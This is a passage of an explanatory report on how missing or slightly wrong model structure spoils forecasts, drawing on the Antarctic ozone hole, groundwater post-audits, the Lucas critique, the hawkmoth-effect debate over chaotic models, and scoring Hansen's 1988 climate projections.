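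Some of the changes added compounds missing from earlier versions, such as chlorine nitrate. Many others concerned hydroxyl (OH), a reactive molecule that releases chlorine atoms from hydrogen chloride. A model with more hydroxyl therefore predicts more ozone loss from CFCs. Cicerone lists five revisions to reaction rates after 1979 that together lowered the calculated amount of hydroxyl at altitudes below 30 km, and the estimates of ozone loss fell as well.

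The Livermore group's other standard forecast, for a large fleet of supersonic aircraft, supports this explanation. Aircraft exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone, but hydroxyl converts them into harmless nitric acid. More hydroxyl should therefore reduce the forecast ozone loss from aircraft and increase the loss from CFCs. The aircraft forecast changed from a 10% ozone loss in 1974 to a 4% gain in 1978 and a 7% loss in 1981. From 1977 onwards, it moved in the opposite direction to the CFC forecast.

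The total was also sensitive because it was a small difference between two large effects. CFCs destroy ozone in the upper stratosphere, which lets more ultraviolet light through to make new ozone lower down. In one of Wuebbles's calculations, a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere and a 10% gain below it, where there is more ozone, produced a total loss of 2%. Those numbers fit a column with 30% of its ozone in the upper part, which would lose 9% of the total there and gain 7% below. If the gain below were only 5%, the total loss would be 5.5%, nearly three times as large.

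By 1985 the estimates seemed to be settling down. Johnston and colleagues noted that the estimates had changed less in the previous four years than in the six before that. They judged that the recognised uncertainties in chemistry and air movement might total as little as a factor of four, and they expected the biggest uncertainty would soon be future amounts of methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide, which are model inputs.

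One calculation they describe shows how this confidence could grow while the models still lacked a process. Stolarski and Douglass ran a model from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center 329 times, with reaction rates drawn at random from within their laboratory uncertainties. The average ozone loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. They then discarded every run that disagreed with measurements of three gases at an altitude of 25 km. The 125 remaining runs, at slightly lower emissions, had an average loss of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. All 329 runs used the same list of reactions, so the narrower range described only the uncertainty in the rates of those reactions. Screening runs against observations is a sensible form of calibration, and Johnston and colleagues recommended it as the standard method for one-dimensional models, but they also warned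 that nobody could quantify the uncertainty due to unknown factors.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply. Total ozone was 5 to 30% lower in 1980–1984 than in 1957–1973, depending on the season, with the largest losses in the southern spring.

This 30% can't fairly be compared with the Academy's 2 to 4%, because the Academy was estimating the eventual global average, which a seasonal loss over one continent lowers by much less than 30%. Models that included latitude as well as altitude are a better comparison. In one of these, CFCs had so far reduced total ozone over the South Pole by 2 to 3%, about a tenth of the largest observed loss. Johnston and colleagues devoted a single paragraph to Farman's paper, saying that modellers had not yet had time to absorb it.

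The ozone losses then got worse. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues report in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes* that the October average at about 80° south, measured by satellite, fell from 319 Dobson units in 1979 to 157 in 1987. Dobson units measure the total ozone above a point on the ground. Between 15 and 20 km up, losses reached 95% in places. No photochemical model had predicted a change of this size.

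Scientists soon had three competing explanations. The first was that chlorine from CFCs, along with bromine from fire-extinguisher chemicals, was destroying ozone unusually efficiently in the cold, isolated Antarctic air. The second was that the air over Antarctica had begun to rise in spring instead of sinking, bringing up ozone-poor air from below. The third was that solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which had then sunk into the lower stratosphere. Each could account for low ozone, so more ozone measurements of the same kind would have done little to distinguish them. The modellers of Freyberg's aquifer had faced the same problem until they had a measurement of flow. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 measured other gases instead and found strong evidence for the chlorine explanation. The ozone-poor air contained very large amounts of chlorine monoxide (ClO) and unusually low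 levels of nitrogen oxides.

### What the gas-phase models lacked

The missing process was a set of reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. During the polar winter, strong winds circle Antarctica and cut off the air inside from warmer air to the north. This air gets so cold, below about −78 °C, that thin clouds of nitric acid and water form in the stratosphere. Most of the chlorine is in storage at that point, as hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which hardly react with each other as gases. On a cloud particle they react quickly:

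ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particle. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which destroy ozone and form chlorine monoxide. Nitrogen dioxide would normally combine with the chlorine monoxide and return the chlorine to a form that doesn't destroy ozone, but the clouds have already taken up much of the reactive nitrogen.

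The usual cycle would still run slowly, because its second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce this low in the stratosphere. But once chlorine monoxide is abundant, two of its molecules can join, and sunlight then breaks up the pair and frees the chlorine. Ozone destruction can therefore continue until nearly all the ozone is gone or warmer air arrives.

A gas-phase model, in which all reactions take place between gases, couldn't reproduce this by changing its reaction rates. The reactions it included left almost all of the Antarctic chlorine in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate through the winter. As Rowland told the Los Angeles Times, "The chemistry's not there." A modeller could have forced the model to release the chlorine by setting a high rate for the reaction between these two gases, contrary to the laboratory evidence, but the model would then also have released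 chlorine over the tropics in July. In the real atmosphere, the rate depends on how much cloud surface there is, which depends on temperature, and the gas-phase models didn't represent this surface.

### Models with and without surface reactions

By 1991 modellers could run both kinds of model over the same decade. Prather, Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Future Chlorine-Bromine Loading and Ozone Depletion*, compared three types. The first included only reactions between gases. The second added reactions on droplets of sulphuric acid, which form a thin layer in the stratosphere all round the world. The third, represented by only three models, also included a simplified version of the polar-cloud chemistry. The table compares the calculated losses of total ozone from 1980 to 1990 with satellite measurements.

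| Latitude and months | Observed loss | Gases only | With sulphate surfaces | With polar clouds as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60° N, January–March | 6–8% | 1–2% | 3–4% | 5–7% |
| 60° N, July–September | 3–4% | 1% | 3% | 3–4% |
| 30° N, January–March | 4–5% | 1% | 2–3% | 2% |
| 30° N, July–September | 1–2% | under 1% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

The gas-phase models underestimated ozone losses everywhere and put them at the wrong altitudes. The models that included reactions on sulphate surfaces gave substantial losses in the lower stratosphere, as observed. Omitting surface reactions had therefore affected the forecasts for Europe and North America, where most of the measurements had come from, as well as those for Antarctica.

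This was a hindcast, and one would hope for a better match after adding a process. The match is still fairly good evidence for the surface reactions. Changing the area of the sulphate layer by a factor of four altered the decade's ozone loss by only about half a percentage point, so the modellers could not simply have adjusted that number to produce any loss they liked. Even the most complete models still produced less than half of the observed loss at 30° north in winter, and the models with sulphate surfaces fell far short near 60° south in winter and spring. Prather and colleagues described the polar-cloud models as still under development.

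The older models had been right about the upper stratosphere. In 1982 Cicerone wrote that there was no serious doubt that chlorine would strongly attack ozone at around 40 km, and frequent revisions to reaction rates had made little difference there. In the 1985 assessment, all the models predicted that continued emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually remove 60 to 80% of the ozone at that altitude. Satellite data had already suggested a fall of nearly 9% between 1971 and 1977. Observations for 1980–1990 confirmed that the upper stratosphere was losing ozone, though the models with sulphate surfaces overestimated the loss near 44 km.

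The forecasts succeeded at 40 km and failed over Antarctica for the same reason. The sulphate layer and the polar clouds lie well below 40 km, so reactions between gases, which the models included, control the ozone at 40 km. A modeller in 1985 could therefore have had good reason to trust a model's forecast for 40 km and much less reason to trust the same model's forecast for 18 km.

### How often do new data overturn a groundwater model?

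A famous case like ozone can't show how common such omissions are, but hydrologists have tried to count them in groundwater models. In 1992, John Bredehoeft and Leonard Konikow argued that nobody can validate a groundwater model. Each one starts from a conceptual model of where the water comes from, which layers carry it and where the system ends. In *The conceptualization model problem* (Bredehoeft, 2005), Bredehoeft found that 20 to 30% of model analyses meet a "surprise", his word for new data that invalidate the conceptual model.

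That is a high rate for a failure that calibration can't repair, but it is only a rough figure. Bredehoeft describes the evidence behind it as "limited empirical data", and the literature he cites consists largely of individual case studies, many of them from aquifers and waste sites in the United States. These are not a random sample of groundwater models. Hydrologists are more likely to return to a site where something has gone wrong, and surprising results are easier to publish, so the true rate could be lower. But surprises go undetected when nobody collects new data after finishing a model, which would make the count too low. Somebody also has to judge whether new data have overturned the conceptual model or only changed some details.

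The count doesn't measure how far the forecasts missed, either. A model based on the wrong picture of an aquifer may still predict water levels tolerably well. Bredehoeft says the problem doesn't make models unusable, though he thinks it gets worse in long-term predictions. It would be a mistake to apply the 20 to 30% figure to climate or economic models, which people build and test quite differently. For groundwater, the figure suggests that forecasters should expect their conceptual model to be wrong fairly often.

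A model of the Sundre aquifer in North Dakota predicted that leakage from the Minot/Lower Souris aquifer above it would replace 98 to 99% of the water pumped out. Pumping lowered the Sundre's water levels by more than 44 feet (13 metres) on average between 1976 and 1998, and *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* puts the leakage at 33% of the pumped water. Another 35 to 53% came from water flowing sideways through the Sundre, and the remaining 14 to 32% came out of storage in the two aquifers or from the bedrock.

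The post-audit blames an inadequate conceptual model. The modellers had not included the whole groundwater system, so the edges of the model affected the results more than they had expected. A simple water budget shows how this can happen:

water pumped = leakage from above + flow from the sides + water taken from storage

If the edges of a model are in the wrong place, or let too little water through, the flow from the sides will be too small. Because the pumping rate is known, another term in the water balance has to make up the difference. Calibration can make the layer between the two aquifers leaky enough to do this, and the model may then match the observed water levels quite well.

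A water manager who believed the original forecast would look for the effects of pumping almost entirely in the upper aquifer, when at least a third of the water was coming from elsewhere in the Sundre. The 33% is an estimate, and the wide ranges for the other sources show how uncertain the budget still was, but no plausible error would bring the leakage back to 98%.

The post-audit also concludes that the original would count as a good model given the data available at the time. This suggests that better workmanship may not prevent surprises.

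### When people respond to the policy

Economies, unlike ozone and groundwater, react to what people expect to happen. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this makes the usual way of forecasting a new policy's effects unreliable, an argument now called the Lucas critique. Economists had estimated the parameters of their models from past data, then changed the policy in the model and calculated the result. Lucas pointed out that people's past behaviour was partly a response to past policy. If the policy changes, their behaviour will change too, and the old parameters will no longer apply.

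The trade-off between inflation and unemployment is the standard example. Suppose that unemployment really follows

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. When prices rise faster than people expected, firms hire more workers for a while. Suppose also that inflation has averaged 2% for many years, with small ups and downs, and that everyone expects it to stay at 2%. An economist who fits a line to those years will find

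unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

This fits the past perfectly. It also implies that a government could reduce unemployment from 5% to 3% by letting inflation rise to 6%. That might work briefly, but once people expect 6% inflation, the true equation gives 5% unemployment again, with inflation still at 6%.

The fitted equation omits expected inflation. The economist couldn't have discovered this from the record because expected inflation had never changed, and another 50 years of data under the same policy would only have made the fit look more secure. In the 1970s, the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time, which was hard to reconcile with a stable trade-off between them.

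The surface reactions behind the ozone hole were always possible and would have taken place whether or not anyone had modeled them. In Lucas's case, the old relationship may accurately describe the past, but the new policy changes it. The critique therefore has little force against a forecast for next quarter under an unchanged policy. How much it matters in practice is an empirical question, since people may be slow to notice a modest change in policy, and economists have long disagreed about how much the parameters of particular models shift.

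Many economists responded by building models from the decisions of households and firms, hoping that people's basic preferences would stay the same when policy changed. By the early 2000s, central banks were using or developing several models of this type. These models typically gave banks little or no role. Savers lent to borrowers at a single interest rate, with no institution between them that could run out of money or stop lending. In some models, borrowers with less wealth had to pay higher interest, but few models included banks that could fail.

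No choice of parameters can produce a banking panic in such a model, because it has no banks. When the financial crisis came in 2008, economists using these models could reproduce the recession only by adding a large external shock. Including banks would have let forecasters ask what would happen to output and employment if banks stopped lending, which would have been useful even if the model still couldn't predict when the crisis would begin.

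### Why nobody saw these factors beforehand

Little ozone loss was visible in the Antarctic before about 1980. The satellite record in Hartmann and colleagues gives October averages of 306 to 337 Dobson units between 70° and 80° south in 1970–1972, and 333 in 1979. By 1984 the average was 240. Polar clouds had formed in earlier winters too, but there had been less chlorine for them to release. Chlorine monoxide molecules also pair up at a rate proportional to the square of their concentration, so doubling the concentration quadruples the rate. A model without the surface reactions could have matched the ozone record up to the late 1970s for much the same reason that the exponential model matched a small population.

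Johnston and colleagues knew that hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate reacted quickly on the walls of laboratory equipment, and thought it quite conceivable that they did the same on sulphuric acid droplets in the stratosphere. They left these reactions out because nobody had measured the rates well enough to justify including them. This standard is understandable, and sea-level projections have left out rapid ice-sheet loss for a similar reason, but leaving a reaction out amounts to setting its rate to zero. It also wasn't obvious which omission would matter. The same passage gives equal prominence to sodium from burnt-up meteors, which turned out to have no part in the ozone hole, and doesn't mention polar clouds.

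Researchers were also looking mainly at other places and quantities. Most models represented the whole globe as one column, and modellers had typically adjusted the air movement in them to match measurements from the northern middle latitudes. Cicerone had complained in 1982 that research focused too much on total ozone and too little on how ozone might shift between altitudes and latitudes. When a NASA satellite recorded the low values over Antarctica, the team at first suspected the instrument. Donald Heath, who was in charge of it, told the Los Angeles Times that the ozone value was so low that they thought something was wrong. They became convinced that the low values were real after reading the British paper, which used ground-based instruments.

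At Sundre, the problem was at the edges of the model, and according to the post-audit, it could be seen only by comparing the forecast with what had happened. Most modelling textbooks recommended post-audits, but they were not routine. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing*, describe another obstacle: teams are slow to change a conceptual model once they have committed to it, because that often means rebuilding the numerical model from the beginning. Using several conceptual models in parallel makes surprises less likely, but the right one may still not be among them.

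Expected inflation was hard to detect because it had to change before anyone could estimate its effect. Banking had a longer record, but the most informative part was old. Rich countries had suffered few severe banking crises since the 1930s, and central banks estimated their models mainly on data from after the Second World War, often from the calm period that began in the mid-1980s. In those years a model without banks was only slightly less accurate, and economists had other reasons to prefer a simpler model.

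## Can a very small structural error ruin a forecast?

The gas-phase ozone models left out a whole set of reactions, and the central banks' models left out the banking sector, so it is easy to see why their forecasts went wrong. If a modeller has instead included every important process, and the equations are wrong by only half a per cent, it seems reasonable to expect the forecasts to be nearly right.

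Roman Frigg and three co-authors, including Leonard Smith, claim in *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* that if a nonlinear model has "only the slightest" structural error, it can no longer be trusted to give probabilities good enough for placing bets, setting insurance premiums or making policy. A model is nonlinear if its output isn't proportional to its input, which is true of nearly every model of weather, climate or populations. Frigg and his colleagues call this problem the hawkmoth effect, a name Erica Thompson introduced in 2013. Thompson and Smith (2013) also argue that a model that is a good approximation doesn't necessarily predict well.

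### Perfect equations and nearly perfect ones

In 1814 Laplace imagined an intelligence, now known as Laplace's demon, that could calculate the future because it knew the laws of nature and the exact state of the world. Frigg and colleagues extend this thought experiment by giving the demon two apprentices with unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice has the true equations but can measure the starting state only approximately. The Freshman has the same imprecise measurements, and his equations are also slightly wrong.

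The Senior's difficulty is the butterfly effect, which Lorenz encountered when he retyped rounded numbers. In a chaotic system, small differences between starting states grow until they are as large as the system allows, so after a while a single run is useless. She therefore runs an ensemble, starting the equations from many states that fit the measurement, and counts how many runs end in each outcome. The real system also started from a state that fits the measurement and follows the same equations, so it behaves like one more member of the ensemble. Her forecasts get vaguer with time, but they remain as informative as her measurements allow.

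The Freshman has no such guarantee. Let φ(x, t) be the state that a system starting from x reaches after time t. Frigg and colleagues write structural model error as

φ_model(x, t) = φ_true(x, t) + δ(x, t)

where δ is the difference between the two. Since no choice of parameter values makes δ vanish, the "true" values are not just unknown but undefined. The formula assumes that the model and the real system have the same kind of state, so that one can subtract one from the other. Often they don't. A climate model's temperature for a cell 100 km wide is a different quantity from a thermometer reading.

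The Freshman hopes that a small δ won't matter. He relies on what Frigg and colleagues call the closeness-to-goodness link, the principle that a model close enough to the truth gives forecasts close enough to be useful. In their precise version, if the model's equations differ little from the true ones over a single step, the probabilities calculated from the two sets of equations should differ little at all later times.

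### The fish pond

Their test case is a pond of fast-breeding fish. The state r is the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and each step lasts a week. The Freshman's model is the logistic map, a step-by-step relative of the logistic growth equation:

next r = 4r(1 − r)

The fish breed so fast that the population overshoots. A half-full pond is completely full a week later, and a nearly full one crashes. The true map mixes in a small amount of a different formula:

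next r = (1 − ε) × 4r(1 − r) + ε × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

With ε = 0 the two maps are identical, and Frigg and colleagues set ε to 0.1. Some algebra gives a simpler form. If L is the value that the Freshman's model gives for next week, the true value is

L − 0.02 × L(1 − L)

The correction is largest when L is 0.5, where it equals 0.005. The model's forecast for one week ahead is therefore never wrong by more than half a per cent of the pond's capacity, and the two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph.

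Here is what the two formulas give if both start from exactly 0.2.

| Week | Model | Truth | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.272 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.660 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.370 | 0.256 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 | 0.529 |

By week 8 the model predicts that the pond is less than half full, when it is really 93% full. The model started from the exact state of the pond, so better measurements wouldn't have helped. The structural error shifts the forecast slightly each week, and ordinary chaos amplifies each shift. On average, the logistic map doubles a small difference every week, and 0.005 doubled seven times is 0.64.

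Frigg and colleagues then gave the Freshman an ensemble. They picked a true starting density at random, chose 1,024 densities consistent with it, and ran all of them forward under both maps. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal bins and used the share of runs in each bin as its probability. After two and four weeks, the model's distribution overlapped fairly well with the true one. After eight weeks, the two distributions were almost completely separate, so the Freshman was giving high probabilities to densities that wouldn't occur.

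One unlucky starting point might have produced this, so they repeated the calculation from 2,048 random starting points. To measure the disagreement at week 8 they used relative entropy:

S = sum over the bins of p_model × ln(p_model / p_true)

S is zero if the distributions are identical. At S = 7, the model gives the outcomes it favours about 1,100 times their true probability, on a geometric average. The model's probabilities were in line with the true ones in only about a quarter of the repeats, and S was 7 or more in almost half. The exact scores depend partly on the small probability assigned to empty bins to avoid dividing by zero, but this choice doesn't affect the main finding that the two distributions often hardly overlapped.

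The result also depends on how well the Freshman knew the starting density, because the map stretches the ensemble as well as the model error. A starting spread of 0.004 would cover roughly the whole range after eight weeks. The ensemble must have started narrower than that for the model's distribution to miss the true one, so the Freshman's error in the starting density was smaller than his equations' error over one week. If his margin of error had been 0.05, the ensemble would have filled most of the range within about five weeks under either map, and his forecast would have been vague but not very misleading. The hawkmoth effect is therefore worst when good measurements make a forecast look precise.

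### Betting on the model

The four-week forecasts looked fairly good, but Frigg and colleagues show that they could still be ruinous. They have the Freshman open a casino that takes bets on which of the 32 bins will contain the density four weeks later. He sets the odds from his model, so an outcome with a model probability of 1/8 pays eight times the stake.

Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and know no more about fish than the Freshman does. In every round, each gambler bets a tenth of their money on the outcomes whose stated probability falls in a fixed range, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds of the first game, seven gamblers had at least ten times their original money and two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then repeated the game from 2,048 starting points, giving the casino £1 million each time. Most of the casinos failed within a few rounds, and the last failed after 40.

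The casino probably loses its money on outcomes to which the model gives a tiny probability. If the Freshman gives an outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000 and it happens, a £100 bet pays £100,000. The same gambler's next stake is about £10,000, and one more such win would cost the casino £10 million. A distribution can look right across most of its range and still be wrong by a large factor where its values are tiny.

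Offering exact odds on every outcome, with no margin for error, is a harsh test of a forecast. An insurer of rare disasters faces a similar one. The same forecasts might have been good enough for a fishery manager who only wanted to know whether the pond would be more than half full in four weeks.

In the pond example, the two distributions differed at week 8 but had started to look similar again by week 16. By week 32 they resembled both each other and the logistic map's natural measure, which is the share of time the system spends in each part of its range over a long period. The starting state no longer mattered by then, and the forecast described what ponds like this one usually do.

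### What structural stability means

Frigg and colleagues use the mathematical theory of structural stability, which the Soviet mathematicians Andronov and Pontrjagin began in 1937, to argue that the pond example illustrates a general problem. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small enough change to its equations doesn't change the overall pattern of its behaviour.

A pendulum without friction is unstable in this sense. It swings for ever, but if it has any friction at all, however slight, it eventually comes to rest. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, gives the formal version. Two maps f and g are topologically conjugate if there is a continuous way of relabelling states, h, with a continuous inverse, such that

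f(x) = h⁻¹(g(h(x)))

Translating a state with h, applying g and translating back gives the same result as applying f. Conjugate maps have matching fixed points and cycles. A map is structurally stable if every map sufficiently close to it is conjugate to it.

Peixoto proved in 1962 that structural stability is the normal case for smooth systems that flow on a closed two-dimensional surface, because every unstable system has a stable one arbitrarily close to it. But such systems can't be chaotic. In 1966 Smale proved that the result fails in higher dimensions, where whole regions of systems contain no stable one. Since a climate model has a huge number of dimensions, Frigg and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume it is structurally stable. They want the burden of proof to fall on anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model.

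Smale's theorem does not show that most systems are unstable. Lam explains that the space of possible systems has infinitely many dimensions, so there is no straightforward way to measure what share of it unstable systems occupy. The theorem also allows for classes of climate models that are stable. Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no rigorous proof that probabilities calculated from an unstable system's equations must diverge from those calculated from slightly different equations. They offer this divergence as a plausible assumption.

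The pendulum shows how much depends on that assumption. If it has a tiny amount of friction, with γ = 0.001 per second in the equations from the start of this report, small swings shrink by only about 3% in the first minute. A frictionless model would forecast that minute very well, although its long-run behaviour is completely different from the truth. After an hour, the real swings would have shrunk by more than 80% and the forecast would be poor.

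Forecasts can also diverge when two maps are equivalent under the theory. The Freshman's map and the true map both rise from 0, reach 1 when the pond is half full, and fall back to 0, and neither has a stable cycle. By a standard theorem about one-humped maps of this kind, they are topologically conjugate and therefore equivalent in this sense, yet their forecasts were far apart by week 8. Mayo-Wilson notes in *Structural Chaos* (2015) that many models in which small changes to the equations lead to divergent futures are structurally stable by the standard definitions.

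Structural stability is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecast will be good at a particular date. This weakens Frigg and colleagues' general argument but does not affect the pond results.

### How far does the pond generalize?

Mayo-Wilson partly supports them. A map is topologically mixing, one of the usual marks of chaos, if states that start in any region, however small, eventually spread to every other region and keep reaching it. Mayo-Wilson defines a counterpart for sets of models, which fixes the exact starting state and varies the model within some tiny distance of a given one. The set is "structurally mixing" if, for any region, there is a time after which, at every moment, at least one of these models puts the state in that region. Mayo-Wilson proves that this holds for any set that contains a continuous, mixing model and all the models that observations can't distinguish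 from it, as long as the states aren't isolated points.

The rough explanation is that changing the map at a single state, even by less than anyone can measure, sends the system to a slightly different next state. If the system is chaotic, that difference then grows rapidly.

The weakness is that "all the models" includes rivals that may match the original everywhere except at a few isolated states, where they jump. Few biologists would take seriously a law of fish breeding that holds at every density except 0.3172. Mayo-Wilson doesn't defend the idea that physical laws are discontinuous, and describes the conclusion as an instance of the problem of induction: many different regularities fit the past but lead to different predictions about the future. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the models' predictions can take to diverge.

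Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, are much more critical. They accept that small changes in structure seem to ruin some forecasts in the way that small changes in the starting state do, but they dispute that this is common. They point out that a lack of structural stability doesn't imply that forecasts will diverge by a large amount, or quickly, or even that they are likely to diverge. Definitions of chaos involve growth over time, often exponential, but the definition of structural stability has no equivalent. Mayo-Wilson makes a similar point, adding that definitions of structural stability don't use probability and that nearly all of them constrain only one time step.

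They also object that the true map in the fish pond is one hand-picked alteration among countless possible ones. The 2,048 repeats don't address this objection, because they varied the starting density but kept the same pair of maps. The choice probably matters little for this pond, though, because the doubling comes from the logistic map itself and would amplify most alterations of similar size in much the same way.

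The choice of the logistic map matters far more. Replacing the 4 with 2.5 makes the fish breed more slowly, and the map is still nonlinear but no longer chaotic. The model's pond then settles at a density of 0.600. If the true map again differs from the model by 0.02 × L(1 − L), the real pond settles at about 0.597, and the forecast stays good forever. So the claim that the slightest structural error compromises any nonlinear model is too strong. Frigg and colleagues allow for special cases without this effect, but a population settling to a steady level is not unusual.

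Nabergall and colleagues also argue that the largest one-step error is a weak measure of how close two models are. Two maps can differ by less than 0.005 everywhere and still have very different slopes, and the slope determines how fast errors grow. This argument doesn't restore the closeness-to-goodness link in the pond example, because the slopes there are also close, differing by at most 0.08 on curves whose slope reaches 4. It is a fair warning about other models, since a modeller who calls an error small has to say what it is small compared with.

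They conclude that modellers must settle the question case by case. They agree that structural error can spoil weather forecasts, citing Hurricane Sandy, and that it can also matter for longer forecasts, citing the ozone hole.

Lam, reviewing the exchange, finds that the two sides agree more than their language suggests. Both accept that structural error is a real worry in some cases, and they disagree mainly about how many. Lam defends the relevance of structural stability against the objection that it describes only the shape of a system's behaviour and not its size. A model with the wrong pattern of long-run behaviour may be useless for some decisions even if nobody can put a number on the error. But Lam accepts that whether a system is structurally stable depends on which changes to its equations one considers. A frictionless pendulum, for example, keeps swinging after a small change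 to its equations that conserves energy, and its instability appears only when friction is allowed.

Two of the original four authors, Frigg and Smith (2022), replied in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*. They count at least four publications in which Winsberg and co-authors had dismissed their argument, and they maintain that the criticisms fail. They argue that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle the model's ability to give probabilities that are useful for decisions.

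This claim is more defensible than the sweeping one of 2014 because it doesn't say that every nonlinear model is affected. It is also much weaker, because a limit in principle may take effect after a week or after a million years. The solar system is chaotic over millions of years, yet astronomers still predict eclipses centuries ahead. Whether a particular forecast is in danger depends on how quickly errors grow in that system, how large they are at the start, and how precise the forecast has to be. Critics who want to judge each case separately are asking for the same information.

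### Weather, averages and a changing climate

The case for the hawkmoth effect is strongest in short-range forecasts of chaotic systems. The atmosphere amplifies small errors within days, and forecasters issue precise probabilities for particular places and times. RealClimate wrote in 2005 that errors in weather models inevitably make them diverge from reality within a few days, however good the starting data. But if outcomes given a 1% chance keep happening every few weeks, a daily forecaster can see that the probabilities are too confident and correct them. Frigg and colleagues say that the Freshman has no way of telling when his probabilities are misleading, but they add in a footnote that there may be a way when a system keeps returning to similar states.

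A small structural error often does much less harm to a forecast of a long-run average than to a forecast for a particular date. In the pond, the average density over many weeks is exactly 0.5 in the model and about 0.4975 under the true map, so the error that made the week-8 forecast worthless shifts the average by half a per cent. The pond is less than a tenth full in 20.5% of weeks in the model and about 20.7% in reality. RealClimate argues similarly that chaos in the atmosphere doesn't necessarily make the statistics of the weather unpredictable.

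Frigg and colleagues warn that a small model error won't always have so little effect on long-run statistics, and the logistic map provides an example. If 3.82 replaces the 4, the density varies irregularly over a wide range. With 3.83, it settles into a cycle of three values, roughly 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, and never again falls between 0.6 and 0.9. Yet the two maps' forecasts for next week differ by at most 0.0025, half the error in the original pond. The two maps differ in a parameter, which keeps the arithmetic simple, but a change in the form of the equation can have the same effect.

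The pond's long-run statistics are fixed because nothing outside it changes. Frigg and colleagues point out that a climate with rising greenhouse gases has no fixed long-run statistics. The recovery in weeks 16 and 32 is therefore no reason to trust climate projections for 2100.

Whether a small error becomes a large one depends on the quantity being forecast. In the simple energy budget that Knutti used, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 3.7 watts per square metre divided by the extra heat that the planet loses for each degree of warming. If a model puts this heat loss at 1.2 watts per square metre and the true figure is 1.1, the model predicts 3.1 °C of warming and the planet warms by 3.4 °C. That difference would matter to a government, but it is roughly proportional to the error in heat loss. For global average temperature, the larger danger is probably a substantial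 error in something like cloud feedback, or a missing process. Abrupt changes, such as the loss of an ice sheet, could be different, because a small error in the threshold may change whether the model predicts that it will be crossed.

Small structural errors are a much greater risk for local forecasts than for global ones. Frigg and colleagues single out UKCP09, a set of official British projections that gave probabilities at scales down to 5 km, including for quantities such as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They say that the hawkmoth effect seriously challenges any rational use of such figures, but that it casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, which basic physics and observations support. Their mathematics doesn't establish how wrong the London figure is. But a forecast that specific depends on many features of the atmosphere that the global energy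 budget doesn't constrain, so its users need a separate reason to believe that small changes to the equations wouldn't greatly alter the probabilities.

Lam proposes judging a projection by whether it is stable enough for its purpose, even if the model behind it isn't structurally stable in the mathematical sense. Modellers can partly test this by changing uncertain parts of the equations and checking whether the conclusion changes. Lam also suggests looking at which kinds of uncertainty dominate at different forecast ranges, and cites Hawkins and Sutton's finding that, for surface temperature averaged over a decade, differences between models tend to outweigh natural variability at longer ranges. The finding doesn't show whether those differences began as tiny errors that grew or were large from the start.

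## How can a simulation model's forecasts be scored fairly against what happened?

Theory alone can't show how fast errors will grow in a particular model, so we also need to compare its old forecasts with what happened. But people can score the same forecasts differently. In 1988 the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published three projections of global warming from one model, and people who look at much the same temperature records still disagree about how good the projections were. Their judgments depend on which projection they score, what they compare it with, and whether they blame the model for warming it projected from emissions that never occurred.

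### Setting up the comparison

A scorer should start from the forecast as first published, including its conditions. Hansen's three 1988 scenarios assumed different future forcings, with rapid growth in A, drastic cuts in C, and something in between in B. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a US advocacy group, stresses in *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be* that Hansen called Scenario A "Business As Usual". But Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* that the 1988 paper described B as "perhaps the most plausible of the three", and they avoid the argument over which scenario to score by scoring all three.

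Scoring only famous forecasts may also make models look more or less accurate than they are. Hausfather and colleagues therefore searched for every paper from before the early 1990s that projected both global temperature and carbon dioxide, and added the main projections from the IPCC's reports. When they couldn't recompute a model's forcings from published formulas, they read the values off printed graphs.

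The next step is to specify the quantity and period to score. Andersen and Lu (2003), in *A post audit of a model-designed ground water extraction system*, checked a model used to design a groundwater treatment system at an ammunition facility. The forecast was good enough for the design, because the system contained the water over the required area as intended, but it overestimated how much water levels would change.

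A fair comparison also has to use the same quantity for the forecast and the observations. Older climate models report air temperature everywhere, while the observed records combine air temperature over land with water temperature at the sea surface, which rises a little more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this difference lowers the observed trend by about 7%, so a perfect model would appear to warm slightly too fast. The researchers start each comparison in the year of publication, because a match with earlier years would be a hindcast.

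### Skill and benchmarks

Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, compared Hansen's forecast with a simple benchmark and found that it had skill. Hausfather and colleagues follow the same approach:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the benchmark)

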